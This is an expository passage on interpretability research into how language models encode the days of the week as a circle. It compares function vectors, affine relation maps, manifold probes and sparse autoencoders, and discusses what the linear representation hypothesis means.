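The average offset in real data would rarely be exactly zero, and a nonzero average could mislead. If the examples only run from Monday to Friday, the four offsets average to a quarter of Fri − Mon. On the ideal heptagon, the length of this average is 0.49 times the radius, so it wouldn't look like noise. But adding it to Monday moves the point slightly towards Sunday, and adding it to Friday moves the point outwards and leaves it nearest to Friday.

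Interventions by Gupta and colleagues showed that an offset between two particular days often works. However, the vector that turns Monday into Tuesday does not work for turning Thursday into Friday.

A single vector can also push every day towards the same target. For example, the vector could point from the centre of the circle towards Friday. If it is one radius long, adding it to Monday gives a point halfway in angle between Saturday and Sunday. It must be about 2.25 radii long for all seven days to end up nearer in angle to Friday than to any other day. That may be enough to make a model talk about Fridays, but it replaces every day with Friday instead of shifting each day by a fixed number of days.

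### Function vectors

A fixed vector can nevertheless make a model answer with the next day. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such vectors from prompts that show a task through ten example pairs and end with a new query. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on many such prompts for one task, and average the output of each attention head at the last token.
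2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Choose the heads with the largest rise across many tasks (10 of the 448 in GPT-J) and add up their averages for the task in question. The sum is the function vector.
4. Add this vector to the last token's activation, about a third of the way through the model, on a prompt with no examples.

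On six tasks, including antonyms and capitals, this raised accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the largest Llama 2 model. These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. Hendel and colleagues discovered function vectors at about the same time, according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025).

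Two further tasks, "next item" and "previous item", mixed weekdays, months and letters with numbers. The table gives some of GPT-J's answers.

| Query | No vector | "Next item" vector | "Previous item" vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Sunday |
| December | December | January | November |
| January | January | February | December |
| z | z | a | y |

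In the few illustrative outputs, both vectors gave the right answer every time, including where the sequence wraps round. Both also greatly improved accuracy on the full tasks, but those scores pool the cyclic items with numbers, so they don't show how reliably the vectors handle Sunday or December.

This doesn't conflict with the proof that no offset can mean "the next day", because the vector is not the displacement from one day to another. In the parallelogram model, the answer is x + v, where x is the day and v the offset. Here the later layers compute the answer from x and v, and that computation can be nonlinear. Suppose they contain one mechanism that moves a day forward and another that moves it back, and v switches on the first. The same v then leads from Monday to Tuesday and from Sunday to Monday, although those displacements point in different directions. The word "after" in a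 question plays a similar role. It starts with the same vector whichever day it refers to, and there is no reason to expect that vector to equal Tue − Mon.

The proof may not apply to v. It assumes that the starting day and the answer come from the same set of seven vectors, but Todd and colleagues add v in an early layer and read the answer at the end. Let s(d) be the early vector for day d and o(d) the final vector for the same day. The final vectors could in principle be arranged so that s(d) + v = o(d + 1) for every day, which would make v an ordinary offset.

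This can work for only one shift, however. If another vector w gives the previous day, then s(d + 2) + w = o(d + 1), and therefore

s(d + 2) − s(d) = v − w

for every day d. Repeating this two-day step seven times leads back to the start, so v − w must be zero, and all seven early vectors are the same. A model that treats the days as distinct can't use plain offsets for both "next" and "previous", yet GPT-J followed both vectors.

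Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors have almost no effect when added in late layers, which suggests that the effect depends on processing in the layers that follow. A function vector does more than favour a set of likely answers. When they replaced the antonym vector with one that favours the same 100 top words in nearly the same proportions, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. A vector that matched the proportions across the whole vocabulary reached 39.6%.

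Oddly enough, the parallelogram sometimes works for the operations themselves. Given a list of countries, one can try to build a vector for "capital of the last country" from three others:

copy the last + capital of the first − copy the first

In GPT-J, this combination was right 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted directly from the task. But the same method was right only 6% of the time when translating the last word into French, and in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 it did worse on capitals than the extracted vector (37% against 73%). These tests did not include adding the "next item" vector to itself. There is no strong reason to expect that to give "two days after", since activating a mechanism more strongly need not make it run twice.

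### Affine relation maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, represented each relation with a matrix W and a vector b instead of a vector alone. If s is the activation for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, then for the relation "plays the instrument" the map

R(s) = Ws + b

should give the last-layer activation from which the model produces "trumpet". W can be a rotation, so circles are no objection to this method.

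They estimated W by averaging the model's Jacobian over eight examples, instead of fitting W to pairs of inputs and outputs. The Jacobian measures how the final activation responds to small changes in s. The averaged Jacobian underestimated how much the output changes, so they multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J in one of their main comparisons. They then checked how often the map and the full model agreed on the answer for new subjects.

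Of 47 relations, 48% had a map that agreed with the model for most subjects. Using only a translation, without W, did clearly worse. For some relations no linear method worked well, and for "company CEO" none agreed with the model more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for one layer to encode them linearly, which is unrelated to cycles.

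The relations covered facts, common sense, grammar and wording, and social biases, but the paper reports no result for calendar shifts. Weekdays would be awkward to test because the method uses eight examples and there are only seven weekdays. With months, four would be left for testing. Restricting the map to the weekday plane would help, because three days are enough to fit it there and the other four can test it.

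The Jacobian could also cause errors. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama responds much less to small movements along the circle at a day than between days. A map built from Jacobians computed at the days might therefore make the circle much too small, even if the model gets every answer right. Multiplying the map by a constant might correct this, but nobody seems to have checked.

### Probes

One direction is enough to detect one day. On the ideal heptagon, Monday scores 1 along its own direction, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other days score lower, so any threshold between 0.62 and 1 picks out Monday. The weekend is even easier to detect because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. Both score 0.90 along the direction halfway between them, while Friday and Monday score 0.22. But no line in the plane separates Monday and Thursday, which are not neighbours, from the other five days.

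A single scale for the whole week works badly. If we number the days from 0 to 6 and fit the best linear probe in the plane, the prediction for day n is

3 − cos(360°n/7) − 2.08 sin(360°n/7)

which gives these values:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Prediction | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.80 | 5.25 | 4.00 |

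The probe puts Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday. It still explains 66% of the variance, and someone who saw only that figure might well conclude that the model has a direction for how late in the week a day is.

With more dimensions, the same probe can fit the days perfectly, but it could then fit any other order just as well. A circular probe like the one Engels and colleagues used is a better choice because its two coordinates together give the angle without a break at the end of the week.

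All of these probes require the researcher to decide in advance what to predict. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, removes that requirement. An ordinary probe tries to predict a fixed quantity z, such as the year. Modell's "Manifold Probe" also searches for the function f(z) that the activations predict best, by minimising

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b)²

plus penalties for large weights and for functions that are not smooth. Here xᵢ is the activation for example i. The function must have an average of zero and a variance of one, since otherwise the best choice would be a constant. After finding the first function, the probe looks for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A second regression then finds the direction uₖ in which each function moves the activation, and the curve is

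φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

On an ideal circle, the first two functions should be a sine and a cosine (or some rotation of them), since both are exact linear functions of position in the plane. The method would find the circle without anyone specifying one.

Modell tested this with Llama 2 7B on the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and of 17,381 places in the United States, but not on weekdays or months. For release dates, the first function was close to the year itself, so an ordinary probe would have found it. The other functions contained information that such a probe misses. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, five of them roughly separated the decades, though the activations predicted only 34% to 44% of their variance.

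Adding points from the curve also changed the model's answers. Modell scaled these points up 100 times, added them to the activation at the end of a title, and recorded how often the model gave a release year within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and disappeared by layer 20 of 32. Because the points were scaled up so much, this is better evidence that the model responds to these directions than that it relies on them at their normal size.

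To apply the probe to weekdays, the smooth functions would have to join up at the end of the week, which the method allows but these experiments did not need. Because z would have only seven possible values, the probe would also need many different sentences for each day. Modell estimates that large models may require tens of thousands of examples, unless PCA is used first to reduce the number of dimensions. The probe also assumes that the concept and the rest of the sentence contribute separate vectors that are added together. This seems reasonable for weekdays, since Gupta and colleagues found that the surrounding text shifts all seven by the same vector.

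### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a different problem, because a circle has no natural axes. A horizontal and a vertical direction describe it no better than the same pair turned by 20°. In the artificial-data tests by Engels and colleagues, SAEs spread many dictionary vectors around the circle, but this doesn't give a unique set of directions either. If the points are evenly distributed around the circle, turning all the dictionary vectors together by any angle changes neither the error nor the sparsity, so two training runs can give different dictionaries that are equally good.

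The week is less ambiguous than a continuous circle because its seven corners are fixed. A dictionary with one vector for each day, only one of them active at a time, reproduces an ideal heptagon exactly and is as sparse as possible. The order of the days is then encoded only in the angles between the vectors, so anyone who inspects the vectors one at a time will find seven separate day detectors.

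Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved shape:

- Capture: a small fixed group of vectors spans the shape, and the same group is active at every point. A circle needs two.
- Shattering: each vector covers its own part of the shape, and they are rarely active together.
- Dilution: many vectors overlap and partly duplicate each other, so that no small group accounts for the shape.

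They proved that an idealised encoder achieves capture if the error is small, the dictionary contains k vectors that span the shape's k dimensions, and every two dictionary vectors have a cosine below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2, so the limit is one third. If seven vectors are spread evenly round the weekday plane, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, so the guarantee doesn't cover a dictionary of day detectors.

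Their artificial data contained 48 shapes of eight kinds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. Each of the two million data points was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. SAEs with 512 dictionary vectors came closest to capture when they could use about four vectors per data point. With more, they moved toward dilution, and with fewer, they used the same vectors for unrelated shapes. The amount of sparsity, which researchers usually choose for other reasons, can therefore determine whether an SAE captures a circle.

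Bhalla and colleagues trained two dozen SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 vectors, and most of the designs allowed 64, 128 or 256 to be active at once. For the main analysis, they kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The weekday data came from 420 sentences of the form "It's {time} on {day}".

To test for capture, they picked dictionary vectors one at a time, choosing those that best explained a shape, and measured how quickly the reconstruction improved. It kept improving well past the number of dimensions the shape needs, as it would under dilution. That curve is an average over many shapes, so it doesn't show how severe the dilution is for weekdays. The weekday plots show dictionary vectors that respond to particular days. Some SAEs divide the space between days by angle and others along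 straight lines, so the boundaries depend partly on the choice of SAE.

The circle is also more consistent across SAEs than the individual vectors are. When Bhalla and colleagues compared dictionaries from different SAEs, the vectors matched poorly, but their responses along a given shape matched strongly. They think this could explain why SAEs trained on the same data often learn different features, which others had counted as a failure of the method. This is plausible for curved concepts, but it explains little about features that are single directions.

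Grouping the vectors correctly is the hard part. Bhalla and colleagues took three vectors each for days, colours and temperatures, and tried five measures of similarity to see which would sort the nine into their groups. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle, failed. Two measures of which vectors are active together worked best. One was a simple conditional probability. The other came from the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets:

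p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jₐᵦ sₐ sᵦ + Σ hₐ sₐ )

Here sₐ is 1 if vector a is active and −1 if it isn't, hₐ accounts for how often it is active, and Jₐᵦ measures the direct link between vectors a and b once the others are taken into account. Vectors that are always active together have a positive J, while detectors for Monday and Tuesday should have a negative one, because when one is active the other isn't. Both positive and negative values can show that two vectors belong to the same shape. However, the test used only nine hand-picked vectors, and Bhalla and colleagues themselves call this kind of grouping a workaround.

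They treat the splitting of a shape into local detectors as a shortcoming of SAEs. That seems right for colours or temperatures, but it is less clear for weekdays, since Gupta and colleagues found that few activations in ordinary text fall between one day and the next. If the days are seven separate points, seven detectors describe them well and omit only their order.

### What "linear" means

Engels and colleagues changed "Linear" in their paper's title to "One-Dimensionally Linear" for the published version, after other researchers objected that a circle in a plane is not evidence against linearity. Engels and colleagues now agree. They say the discussion led to a consensus on the two-part form of the linear representation hypothesis, and they dispute only the first part.

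Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the superposition work, argued for the broader meaning in a July 2024 note, *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* On this view, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and become stronger by scaling, and such a feature can have several dimensions. Modell likewise considers curved shapes compatible with the hypothesis, because linear projections can still extract information from them. Bhalla and colleagues use the narrower meaning, in which a concept is a single direction, so they exclude curved shapes.

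Much of the disagreement is thus about a word, but the narrower claim is one that people have held and built tools on. Engels and colleagues propose to replace it with

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and each matrix Vᵢ places that list in its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. For the weekdays, f would be the pair (cos θ, sin θ).

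One way to defend one-dimensional features is to count the cosine and the sine as two features. The algebra allows this, and Engels and colleagues point out that any sum of multi-dimensional features can also be written as a sum of one-dimensional ones. But neither coordinate has a meaning of its own, so splitting the circle this way keeps the wording of the hypothesis while giving up the idea that each direction stands for a concept.

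The other, better reply is that "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on are seven features with a direction each, and "day of the week" is merely our name for the group. SAEs with large dictionaries find features much like these, and the empty arcs between the days also fit this view. But superposition alone does not explain the angles, such as why Monday lies closer to Sunday than to Thursday. We have to add that features which occur in similar contexts lie close together, as Prieto and colleagues found. The circle is then an arrangement of seven one-dimensional features.

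So the circles refute the claim that one direction represents the day of the week as a single quantity. They are compatible with each day having a direction, and they support the claim that activations are sums, because the day's position and the shift from the surrounding text add up. The cyclic order of the days is enough by itself to make fixed offsets fail.

A stronger counterexample to linearity comes from much smaller networks. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to repeat the sequence afterwards. Some of them stored the position of a token in the size of its vector and not in its direction. In simplified form, a sequence of three tokens becomes

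h = a + 0.1b + 0.01c

where a, b and c all come from the same set of token vectors. No fixed projection isolates b, because a occupies the same directions and is ten times as large. The network has to identify a and subtract it before it can read b, rather like peeling an onion. This contradicts even the broader version of the hypothesis, which allows each feature a subspace of several dimensions. The evidence comes from small networks trained on one artificial task, so it shows that such codes are possible without showing that language models use them. The weekday circle is not stored this way, since it lies in a fixed plane and a linear probe can read the day from it.
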